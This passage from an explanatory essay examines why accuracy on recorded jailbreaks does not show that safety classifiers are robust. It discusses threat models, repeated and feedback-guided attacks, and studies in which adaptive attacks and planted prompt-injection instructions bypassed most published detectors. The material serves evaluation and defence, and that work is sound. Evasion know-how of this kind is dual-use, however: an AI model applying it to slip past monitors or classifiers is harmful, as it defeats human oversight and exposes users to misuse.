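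A fixed set of examples can include attacks that an adaptive program produced. The BELLS dataset, from *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), includes jailbreaks from a program that repeatedly queries a language model and refines its request. The detectors received the finished prompts and had no influence on them. Waibl and colleagues left such attacks out of their jailbreak dataset because the prompts are tied to the model they were made for, so in their view a detector's score on them depends partly on that model.

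The Joint Research Centre study reports misses in two ways. Bassani and Sanchez placed their 100 unsafe prompts into 84 jailbreak templates from online forums. On average, the 15 models missed about 13% of the resulting prompts, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10%. Using the same attacks, the researchers then counted an unsafe prompt as missed if at least one of the 84 templates got it through. By that count, nine of the 15 models, including Llama Guard 3 8B, missed all 100 prompts. The second figure matters to an attacker who can try every template on a public list, and a reader who saw only the first would think that Llama Guard 3 8B was 90% safe.

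In another experiment, a program used the guardrail model under test to guide its search for text to add to each unsafe prompt. One added token got past the models 44.5% of the time on average, and four got past every model at least 81% of the time. Because these attacks were adapted to the classifier under test, the results are evidence about robustness in a way that the 13% is not. The abstract gives the 44.5% without the template results, and a careless summary could present both as success rates of "known jailbreaks".

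Papers also differ in which examples they use to calculate attack success rates. *Poly-Guard* counts only unsafe examples that all five models in its comparison flagged before the attack. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of unsafe examples before an attack, and the attack gets a quarter of the rest past it. The attack success rate is 25% by this definition, but the classifier misses 40% of all unsafe examples under attack, assuming it still misses the original 20%.

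### Recorded attacks without matching harmless examples

A classifier can catch recorded attacks by recognising the jailbreak template instead of the harmful request inside it. In the Joint Research Centre tests, a guardrail model called MD-Judge caught every unsafe prompt in every jailbreak template, but it also flagged 89% of the safe prompts placed in the same templates. This result gives little reason to think that MD-Judge would catch the same harmful request in an unfamiliar template. Some developers may still be content to block anything that looks like a jailbreak, since few ordinary users write that way.

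In BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues tested detectors on 990 plain prompts, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreaks from three families. They compared five specialised products with general-purpose models, which they asked whether each prompt was harmful. LLM Guard, one of the products, caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the plain harmful requests. (The paper's main table appears to swap these two columns, since its results by type of harm show LLM Guard catching almost no plain requests.) OpenAI's GPT-4 caught about 87% of both the jailbreaks and the plain harmful requests, and flagged 1.5% of the plain harmless prompts.

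Mariaccia and colleagues combined the results into a BELLS score, a weighted average of recall on jailbreaks (one quarter), recall on plain harmful requests (one quarter) and the share of plain harmless prompts that the detector lets through (one half). GPT-4 scored 0.926 and LLM Guard 0.700. A detector that flags everything or nothing would score 0.5, so LLM Guard is only 0.2 above that baseline.

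The BELLS score leaves out harmless requests inside jailbreaks because the researchers considered them ambiguous. *BELLS-O* includes them and labels them harmless. On these prompts, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of them, compared with about 10% of the plain harmless prompts in BELLS. The product may have changed between the two studies, but the different choice of harmless examples probably explains much of the increase.

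The newer study also revises the older one's main conclusion, that general-purpose models are better than specialised products at detecting misuse. Waibl and colleagues still found that general-purpose models were better at detecting jailbreaks. For plain harmful requests, the best specialised detectors caught about as many as the best general-purpose models, and specialised detectors were typically about five times faster. Two specialised detectors did best on prompt injection, although the researchers had asked the general-purpose models to look for harm, not injections.

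### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a system does under recorded attacks than on plain requests. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the Resilience Gap as

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate on the same prompts under attack

MLCommons tested 39 text models on 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, both in plain form and with publicly known jailbreak techniques applied to each. An automated grader, which makes sizeable errors of its own, judged whether each response broke the benchmark's rules. The average safe rate, meaning the share of responses judged not to break them, fell from 79.89% on plain prompts to 60.07% with jailbreaks, with every model scoring lower under attack.

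These results are for whole models with openly available weights, so they don't show how well a separate classifier would do. A model's response can also be scored as safe because the attack confused the model, whereas a classifier confused by the same prompt might let it through.

Goel and colleagues point out that the size of the gap depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes, because every technique has equal weight. Suppose four techniques reduce a model's safe rate by 40, 20, 10 and 10 points. The average gap is 20 points. Adding four techniques that have no effect would halve it to 10, although an attacker could still use the one that reduces the safe rate by 40. MLCommons (2026) has since introduced a method that starts from a taxonomy of attacks, which should at least make the selection easier to defend. Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not an assessment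 of risk, partly because an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably.

### What recorded attacks are good for

Bassani and Sanchez write that their unsafe prompts have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result shows a weakness but a good one does not show general robustness. For example, Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes are accurate on fixed examples but help little against adaptive attacks.

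Bad results on old, public attacks are still useful because they show that a defence is weak without an expensive red-teaming exercise. One published attack got 87 of the 100 unsafe prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, counting the variant that worked best for each prompt. In *BELLS-O*, 17 of 19 detectors caught less than half of the prompts disguised with one well-known technique. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* attributes failures on unfamiliar attacks to the narrow range of jailbreaks that developers use to build their defences. Testing on a broad set of recorded attacks can show developers which kinds they left out.

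Recorded attacks also suit regression checks, in which a developer reruns the same examples after every change. A fixed set is useful here, and it matters less if some examples were in the training data, because the developer only wants to know whether the classifier still catches the attacks it used to catch. Goel and colleagues recommend setting a maximum Resilience Gap for each kind of harm before a release, and testing again when the model changes or new types of attack appear.

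In a regression check, the developer should hold the false-positive rate constant between versions, because otherwise an update that only lowers the threshold will look like an improvement. Listing the examples whose verdicts changed is also useful. If an update catches 20 attacks that the old version missed and misses 20 that it caught, the total stays the same, but attackers can now use 20 attacks that were blocked before. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique reported by Amazon's researchers in over 99% of cases, and that figure can serve as a baseline. If a later version blocked only 90%, the company would know that an update had reopened a gap it had already closed.

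## Adversarial robustness and why it does not follow from accuracy or low cost

The invented announcement ends by claiming that the detector "protects against jailbreaks". That claim includes attacks by people who will study the detector and write new attacks for it. A regression check can show that the detector still blocks attacks the company has on file, but to make a claim about new attacks, the company first has to say which attackers it has in mind.

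### A definition

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can observe and can spend. Let f be a classifier and T the set of all attackers who fit a given threat model. Each attacker a in T has some probability of producing, within budget, at least one input that is harmful and that f does not flag. The worst-case success rate is the highest of these probabilities:

V(f, T) = max over all a in T of P(a produces a harmful input that f does not flag)

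A lower V means the classifier is more robust against the attackers in T. An input counts as harmful here only if it would get the attacker the help they want. A prompt so garbled that the guarded model gives a useless answer does not count, because the attacker gains nothing by getting it past the classifier.

The miss rate is a different kind of number. If D is the source of the harmful test examples, then

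M(f, D) = P(f does not flag x), for a random harmful example x from D

M is an average over examples the tester chose in advance, while V is a maximum over attackers. A tester can run the same examples through any number of classifiers, but an adaptive attacker's inputs depend on the classifier under attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that if an attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the method does depend on the model, retraining changes the inputs, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

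Two detectors can have the same M and very different values of V. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10 of 1,000 harmful test prompts. A's ten misses have nothing in common, and A flags each of them if you change a word. B misses every prompt in a certain unusual format, and its ten misses are the only test prompts in that format. Both have a miss rate of 1%, but an attacker who works out the format can get any request past B.

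An attacker could submit a random example from the test set and hope that the classifier misses it, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". If T includes that attacker, and the test examples would serve the attacker's goal, V is at least the miss rate M, but it could be as high as 100%.

Real attacks also give only a lower bound on V. If a red-teamer gets past a classifier in 20% of trials, V is at least about 20%, but a better attacker might succeed every time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers can bound the worst case from both sides. Attacks give the lower bound, and a mathematical proof called a certificate can give an upper bound. Certificates have mostly not scaled to large systems, and the size of language models and the complexity of language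 make them even harder to obtain. For a text classifier, the tester therefore usually has only the lower bound. That bound may be far below the true value if the attacks were all automated, since Schwinn and colleagues report that human jailbreakers still outperform automated attacks on language models.

### What a threat model specifies

V means little without a specified threat model. For each part of the threat model, the table gives one version that is easier for the defender and one that is harder.

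| Part | Easier to defend against | Harder to defend against |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The attacker needs an answer to one particular question | Any forbidden answer will do |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows only that a classifier exists | The attacker has a copy of it |
| Feedback | The attacker learns nothing about failed attempts | The attacker sees the classifier's score each time |
| Freedom | The attacker can make only tiny changes to a given text | The attacker can write anything that still gets the help |
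| Budget | Ten messages | Months of work and a large computing budget |

Early research on attacks against image classifiers focused on attackers who could make only tiny changes. Researchers had found that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel it, even if the classifier had labelled the original correctly. Dozens of papers then proposed defences against such changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible, and couldn't find a compelling one. They point out that the attacker in one popular example, who alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, could knock the sign over instead.

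Robustness under one threat model may not carry over to another. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defended handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood many researchers' attempts to break it with small changes. When they allowed any change to the background that left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. A cruder method that needed no knowledge of the model found an error after a median of six attempts.

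People who write jailbreaks have even more freedom, because they don't start from a text they have to preserve. But the prompt still has to get the answer they want. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar position for spammers, who can write an email in any way that still delivers the advertisement.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and computing power to grant the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect everything inside the model, those who see its output scores, and those who see only the final output. All three get large computing resources, because the goal is to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) argues that threat models should include costs, since real attackers avoid attacks that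 are too expensive. Both choices are reasonable, but they define different sets T, and a classifier could do well under one and badly under the other. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer et al.) adds that academic threat models don't always reflect how organisations use AI. For example, researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is part of a larger system.

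The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker has to go first. Testing on recorded attacks gives the defender this advantage, because the attackers finished before the test. After a company deploys a classifier, the attackers move next, and if the company retrains it in response, they can study the new version.

Widening the threat model can never lower V, because T still includes all the original attackers. If a classifier appears in a study to resist well-informed attackers better than poorly informed ones, the well-informed attackers must have missed a more effective attack, since they could have used the same one as the poorly informed attackers. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

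If the announcement stated its threat model, it might read: "A person with one ordinary account, no inside knowledge and 1,000 messages has at most a 5% chance of getting a usable answer to any of these ten questions." This is less catchy than "protects against jailbreaks", but it is specific enough that a sceptic could try to refute it.

### Three simple detectors

It helps to try the definition on detectors so simple that their properties are obvious.

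| Detector | Running cost | Miss rate on recorded attacks | False-positive rate | Worst-case success rate (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases from recorded attacks | Almost nothing | 0% | Low | Close to 100% |
| Rule that blocks everything | Almost nothing | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert review of every exchange | Very high | Low | Low | Possibly low |

A developer builds the phrase list by taking a distinctive phrase from every recorded attack, then blocks any prompt that contains one. The list catches every attack used to build it, and if the phrases are unusual enough, it rarely blocks an ordinary prompt. It could easily be 99% accurate on a test set made from those attacks and ordinary traffic. But an attacker can get past it by rewording a prompt, so V is close to 100% for anyone who can send a few messages.

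A rule that blocks every input is perfectly robust, because no harmful input gets through, but it is useless because it also blocks every harmless one. Robustness, like recall, should therefore be reported with a false-positive rate.

Expert review may come closest to being both accurate and robust, but it is very expensive. If an expert takes two minutes per exchange, a million exchanges take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for about 19 people. Experts can also be fooled. Gilmer and colleagues mention camouflage and disguises, and evidence that people in a hurry can misjudge subtly altered images. In cybersecurity, even an expert with plenty of time may be unable to tell whether a request comes from a defender or an attacker.

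The phrase list and the rule that blocks everything use about the same amount of computation, but the phrase list has the worst possible V and the rule has the best. Robustness therefore can't be inferred from computation alone. An activation probe with random weights, for example, would use exactly as much computation as a trained one.

### Repeated attempts

Even if attackers couldn't adapt, they could try more than once. If each attempt has probability m of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

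1 − (1 − m)^n

A detector with 99.9% recall misses 0.1% of attacks. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with that 0.1% chance of being missed, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
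| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Cutting the miss rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps, but a program that sends requests automatically may not take long to make the extra attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a classifier recognises the topic of a request, it may catch every rewording, so 1,000 similar attempts could have little more chance of success than one. If the classifier always gives a prompt the same verdict, an attacker who sends one prompt 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance, so 63% is not a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

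Feedback also makes attempts depend on each other, but in the attacker's favour. Imagine that a prompt involves ten choices with two options each, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 versions, and that exactly one version gets past the detector. The miss rate over all versions is just under 0.1%. An attacker's chances then depend on what they can observe and remember:

- An attacker who picks versions at random and keeps no record has about a 62% chance of success in 1,000 attempts.
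- If the attacker learns which versions failed and never repeats one, the chance rises to about 98%.
- If the attacker sees a score that improves with every correct choice, they can change one option at a time, keep the changes that help, and succeed within 11 attempts.

The detector and its miss rate are the same in all three cases. The example shows how a little feedback can make a large space of prompts much quicker to search, although language is far more complicated than ten independent choices and no real classifier's score improves so regularly.

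A successful attacker can also reuse what worked. The formula gives the chance of a first success, but the next attempt may be almost certain to work if the attacker has found a pattern, such as detector B's format, rather than one lucky wording.

### The argument in numbered premises

The case against reading an accuracy score as a robustness score has three logical steps and three empirical ones.

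1. The tester chose the test examples without reference to this classifier. (Empirical: it depends on how the tester built the test set.)
2. The miss rate is an average over those examples, so at best it estimates how often the classifier misses inputs from the same source. (Logical.)
3. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs after observing this classifier, so they can come from outside that source or from a rare part of it. (Logical: it follows from the definition of an adaptive attacker.)
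4. The classifier misses some harmful inputs that would serve the attacker. (Empirical.)
5. Some attacker in the threat model can find one of those inputs within budget, with a probability well above the miss rate. (Empirical.)
6. Therefore, the score does not bound an adaptive attacker's success. (Logical.)

The conclusion does not depend on premises 4 and 5. A bound has to hold for every classifier with the same score, and the phrase list is a counterexample, with a miss rate of 0% and a V close to 100%. Premises 4 and 5, which are empirical, are needed for the stronger claim that attackers will do much better against a particular classifier than its miss rate suggests. If either premise is false for that classifier, the classifier is robust, but a reader can't tell this from the score alone.

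Premise 4, that usable misses exist, is hard to deny. A single miss in the test set confirms it if the prompt would have got a useful answer. Finding no misses doesn't refute it, because any test set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber the prompts in any test set.

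The disagreement is about premise 5, that an attacker can find one of these misses within budget. A rare miss isn't necessarily hard to find. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work on an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one in 100 million test examples wrong. They caution that nobody had shown the same close link between accuracy and robustness for real image datasets. Nasr and colleagues report that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. That result supports premise 5 for those 12 defences but doesn't prove it for others.

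### Most misusers are unsophisticated

Some practitioners object that such attackers are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues cite abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics, and say that security teams have therefore not prioritised the defences researchers propose. Many attacks in research papers use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. In a 2023 presentation of their work, Apruzzese and colleagues say they searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions.

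This objection is a good reason for a company to give most weight to the kinds of attackers it actually sees when it predicts how much misuse will get through next month. The company may also be right to fix simple gaps first, as *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends to people who test AI systems.

An attacker can be both unsophisticated and adaptive. A person who rewords a request after a refusal is adapting without any mathematics. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing websites and found that attackers could still evade it with tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector without seeing inside it, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

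A few persistent people can also account for most of the successes. Suppose 10,000 misusers face a detector with a 0.1% miss rate, and 9,900 of them try once while the other 100 make 1,000 independent attempts each. About 10 of the 9,900 will get through, and about 63 of the 100 will get through at least once, so 1% of the misusers make up about 86% of those who succeed. If one of the persistent misusers publishes a method that works, the 9,900 can copy it without any skill.

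The evidence on whether real attackers compute gradients is also limited, because an attacker who evades a detector unnoticed won't appear in an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they returned to the question at the end of their talk.

### The classifier is secret

A classifier's robustness should not depend on keeping its design secret, though a developer might argue that outsiders can't study a design they have never seen. Military cryptographers had the same argument in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six conditions for a military cipher. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must remain safe to use even if the enemy gets hold of it.

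Kerckhoffs meant that a system's security should not depend on hiding the tables, code books and devices that all its users need. Correspondents would still keep secret their key, the short piece of information that they agree on and can change. He reasoned that even if nobody takes a bribe, a secret held by too many people is at risk whenever one of them goes into battle.

Schwinn and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, where defences that relied on obscurity often turned out to be weak. The principle applies most directly to guardrail models that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, because attackers can test attacks on their own copies. A company can keep its classifier private, but employees, contractors and business partners may know something about it.

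A classifier's learned weights are only weakly comparable to a cipher's key, which limits any attempt to rescue the objection by treating them as one. Each verdict gives an attacker some information about the classifier's decision boundary, whereas sending messages with a good cipher doesn't give away the key. The contestants who beat the phishing detector never saw its design. Replacing the weights also means retraining the classifier, and the new version may have many of the same gaps. Even with ciphers, where Kerckhoffs thought it essential that correspondents could change the key, he warned against relying on them to do so in the middle of a long campaign.

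Secrecy can still make an attacker's work harder. An attacker without a copy of the classifier has fewer options, so V may be lower. Gilmer and colleagues endorse older advice that defenders should assume as little secrecy as is realistic, and that assuming an all-knowing attacker can be too pessimistic. A company can fairly claim robustness against outsiders if it says that the claim depends on the classifier staying private.

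### Rate limits and account bans stop repeated attempts

The repetition arithmetic applies only if nobody interferes with the attacker, but a company can limit how many messages an account sends or close the account. If the company bans an account after five flagged prompts and an attacker can open ten accounts, the attacker can fail at most 50 times. With a miss rate of 0.1% and independent attempts, the chance of success falls from 63% to about 5%.

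Other industries use such measures. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited image, which would leave an attacker very few attempts. They add that a weak classifier might be enough if users can flag prohibited content that it misses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, the first of which block attackers who send many queries. The system doesn't respond instantly, so spammers get less feedback. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented attacks and argues that defenders could have largely prevented some of them with ordinary controls, such as restricting how people use a model's predictions and auditing the results.

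These controls lower V, and a developer should get credit for them. But the credit applies to the whole system, and someone has to check that the controls work. A company that sells only the classifier can't assume that its customers will ban anyone.

Bans are also difficult to apply to chatbots. When harmful requests are rare, most flags can be false alarms, so a strict policy would ban many innocent users. In a prompt injection, the attacker may have no account to ban. Hiding feedback is hard because a chatbot's users see a refusal at once. Notices like the one for Fable 5, which show users when a classifier has intervened, are fairer to honest users but also show attackers that an attempt has failed. Attackers can also practise on a downloadable classifier with similar weaknesses, which leaves the company with no record of their attempts. If 1,000 people each make one independent attempt,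 the chance that at least one succeeds is the same 63%, although nobody has exceeded a limit.

Kerckhoffs disagreed with officers who thought a cipher only had to hold out for three or four hours because wartime orders soon lose their importance. Some messages matter for longer, he replied, and an enemy who deciphers one message can instantly read every later one with the same key. Rate limits likewise slow the search for a jailbreak, but whoever finds a universal one can then use it quickly. The delay helps most when a company watches for attacks and fixes the weakness before the attacker finds it.

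### Better accuracy usually brings better robustness

Researchers on image classifiers have argued for years about whether a more accurate classifier, which makes fewer mistakes, is also harder to attack, partly because many defences against small changes made the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues objected that such a defence could make a system less secure, since an attacker free to submit any image would have more errors to choose from. They advised researchers to assume that a loss of accuracy has this effect. On the artificial dataset with the very low error rate, neural networks were already almost as robust to small changes as their accuracy allowed, so they could become much more robust only by becoming more accurate.

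In a separate passage of the paper, Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors. He argued that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. For example, detectors A and B make the same number of errors on the test set, but B's are much easier to exploit. Goodfellow thought developers should weigh accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect to face attackers.

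The calculation is simple if all errors matter equally. Suppose a robust model has an error rate a points higher than an ordinary model on normal inputs, but b points lower under attack. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

p > a / (a + b)

In one published comparison of image classifiers, the break-even point was 7.1%. This implies that the more robust model avoided about 13 errors under attack for every extra error it made on the same number of normal inputs. The developer of a safety classifier would also have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed request for weapons advice, which is much harder.

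The objection holds for very inaccurate classifiers. If a classifier misses 40% of plain harmful requests, an attacker hardly needs to adapt, and improving the classifier's accuracy will probably help. Accuracy and robustness may also rise together across many classifiers, but that wouldn't show that a particular accurate classifier is robust. Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers had similar accuracy but differed in how easily attacks fooled them.

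### No test can prove robustness

Someone could accept nearly everything above and still object that no company can ever show that its classifier is robust, because every attack gives only a lower bound on V and nobody can produce a useful certificate for a large text classifier. On this view, distinguishing robustness from accuracy helps no one, since robustness can't be proven.

A developer who has blocked every attack so far can't rule out a better one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined, all of which a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that follow-up studies showed to be less robust than first reported.

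But those results also show why the distinction is useful. The follow-up studies could show that a defence was not robust, even though they could not have proved that one was. A developer who learns that a defence is weak can fix it or add other safeguards, whereas one who trusted the original figures would have kept relying on defences that didn't work.

Failed attacks are informative too, but how informative depends on who tried and how hard. If skilled people spend thousands of hours attacking a classifier, with good feedback and a reward for success, their failure is better evidence of robustness than the classifier blocking 30 old jailbreaks. It supports a claim about attackers with similar skills and resources, which may be all a company needs. Apruzzese and colleagues say that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so the aim of a defence is to make attacks require more of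 them.

Kerckhoffs took the same practical view of ciphers. His first condition was that a system should be impossible to decipher in practice, if not mathematically. He conceded that no mathematically unbreakable system could meet his other conditions, but still thought it worth knowing which ciphers an experienced codebreaker could solve in less than an hour.

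## What happened when tests let the attacker adapt

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly designed attacks against specific defences that had done well in their developers' own tests. Most of the defences failed. This work began with image classifiers and has since moved on to the detectors that protect language models.

### Three re-tests of image classifiers

The earliest of these re-tests is the closest to the subject of safety classifiers because it tested detectors. By 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to detect images altered to fool a classifier, claiming that these images differed measurably from natural ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten of these methods and defeated all ten, using attacks with new objectives that took the detectors into account. They concluded that the properties the detectors relied on were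 not intrinsic to altered images. Earlier attacks had produced those properties, presumably because they were not designed to evade a detector.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences whose developers claimed robustness even against attackers who could inspect the whole model. Seven made gradients useless to the attacker, which stopped standard attacks from finding the classifier's errors but did not remove those errors. The researchers got past six of the seven completely and one partially, without giving the attacker more power than the original papers had allowed.

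Developers then began to run adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences. Their attacks circumvented all 13, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks and claimed that the defences were robust. A developer's claim that a defence survived adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence unless readers can judge how good those attacks were.

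Adversarial training did better. Nasr and colleagues say it provides meaningful robustness on images, provided that the developer keeps generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. Even then, the model is robust only to the kinds of attack used in training.

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Simple programs that need little compute find an image classifier's errors far better than people do, but automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people routinely outperform them. Nasr and colleagues think this is why many developers test with old prompts, or run a general-purpose attack on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence. They think language-model defences are tested less well now than image classifiers were a decade ago.

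### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

| How the defence works | Defence | Adaptive attack success rate |
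|---|---|---|
| Adds protective instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Protect AI | 90% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check that is hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
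| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Defenses often did much worse than originally claimed. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against it 2% of the time. In this benchmark, a model acts as an assistant with tools such as email, and the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 96% of the time on a selection of tasks from the same benchmark.

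When the attacking program had no information about the MELON defence, it succeeded 76% of the time. When it had full details of the paper and the software, it succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy gave some protection, but not enough to make MELON safe.

Nasr and colleagues looked through the search program's attempts and noticed no strategy that was completely absent from the research literature or the internet. The program's advantage seems to have come from fitting a known strategy to a particular target. A fixed test set could therefore contain examples of every strategy that defeated these defences and still produce an attack success rate near zero.

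These percentages can't be used to rank the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed the procedure in each original paper, so the benchmarks, the guarded models and the attackers' goals differ. They also gave the attackers ample computing power, so someone with only a free account and a few hours would presumably do worse.

### How much the detectors helped

The four detectors are the part of the study most relevant to safety classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 AgentDojo cases. The search program had up to 800 attempts at each case and received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. The table compares its results with those of a single fixed attack from the benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed for its user.

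| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

(The Protect AI results leave out some attacker goals that were impossible with that detector, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.)

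PIGuard was perfect on the fixed attack. It still performed best of the four detectors against the adaptive attacker, and it noticeably lowered the attack's success rate on both models. But the system with PIGuard completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the small signs of robustness would remain if these detectors were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

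The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector. A developer who tested PromptGuard only with that model and that attack would have seen a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the detector. Under adaptive attack, the rate was 75% with or without PromptGuard. Developers can find out what the detector contributes only by also testing the model without it.

The detectors did slow the attacker down. In the cases where the search program succeeded, it needed a median of 13 attempts to find its first success against unguarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 21 and 46 with a detector. A program can make 46 attempts quickly, so the delay is little protection by itself. It could matter more if the company closes accounts after a few flagged attempts.

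Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which people attacked the detectors without seeing a confidence score or knowing that a defence might be present, though they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions. The contestants found hundreds of successful attacks. Critics could reasonably object that real attackers rarely see a detector's confidence score, but this result weakens that objection.

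A better reason for caution is that three of the four detectors are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The version of PromptGuard in the contest has only 86 million parameters. The results are strong evidence against small detectors of this kind, but they don't show how larger ones would do. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are larger, held up much better against human attackers.

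Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence. Detectors are easy to add to a system and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. However, many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages, which a detector can't flag without also flagging a lot of real ones.

### People against the search program

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues could compare the entrants with the search program on 29 combinations of a defence, a model and a task. The program succeeded on 69% of these combinations, while the entrants collectively succeeded on all of them.

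This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each combination while the program ran only once. Individual contestants' results were much closer to the program's. Of the three who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The researchers expect that running the program several times would have improved its result considerably. The 100% therefore shows that somebody could find a weakness in every defended system in the comparison, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than a program.

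In the same contest, only about 1% of submissions succeeded when GPT-5 Mini was behind PromptGuard. The 1% success rate per submission and the 100% success rate per combination are both accurate, but a reader shown only the first would think the defence much stronger than a reader shown only the second.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. This is more likely because different people attempted the two challenges, or because they practised on one before trying the other, than because the detector made attacks easier. When participants choose which challenges to attempt, the average success rate per submission is a poor measure of a detector's effect.

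### Prompt injection again, in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published defences on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues had also attacked all seven. The tests used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each defence faced five families of fixed attacks and six adaptive attack programs. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack of each type against Qwen3-4B.

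| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
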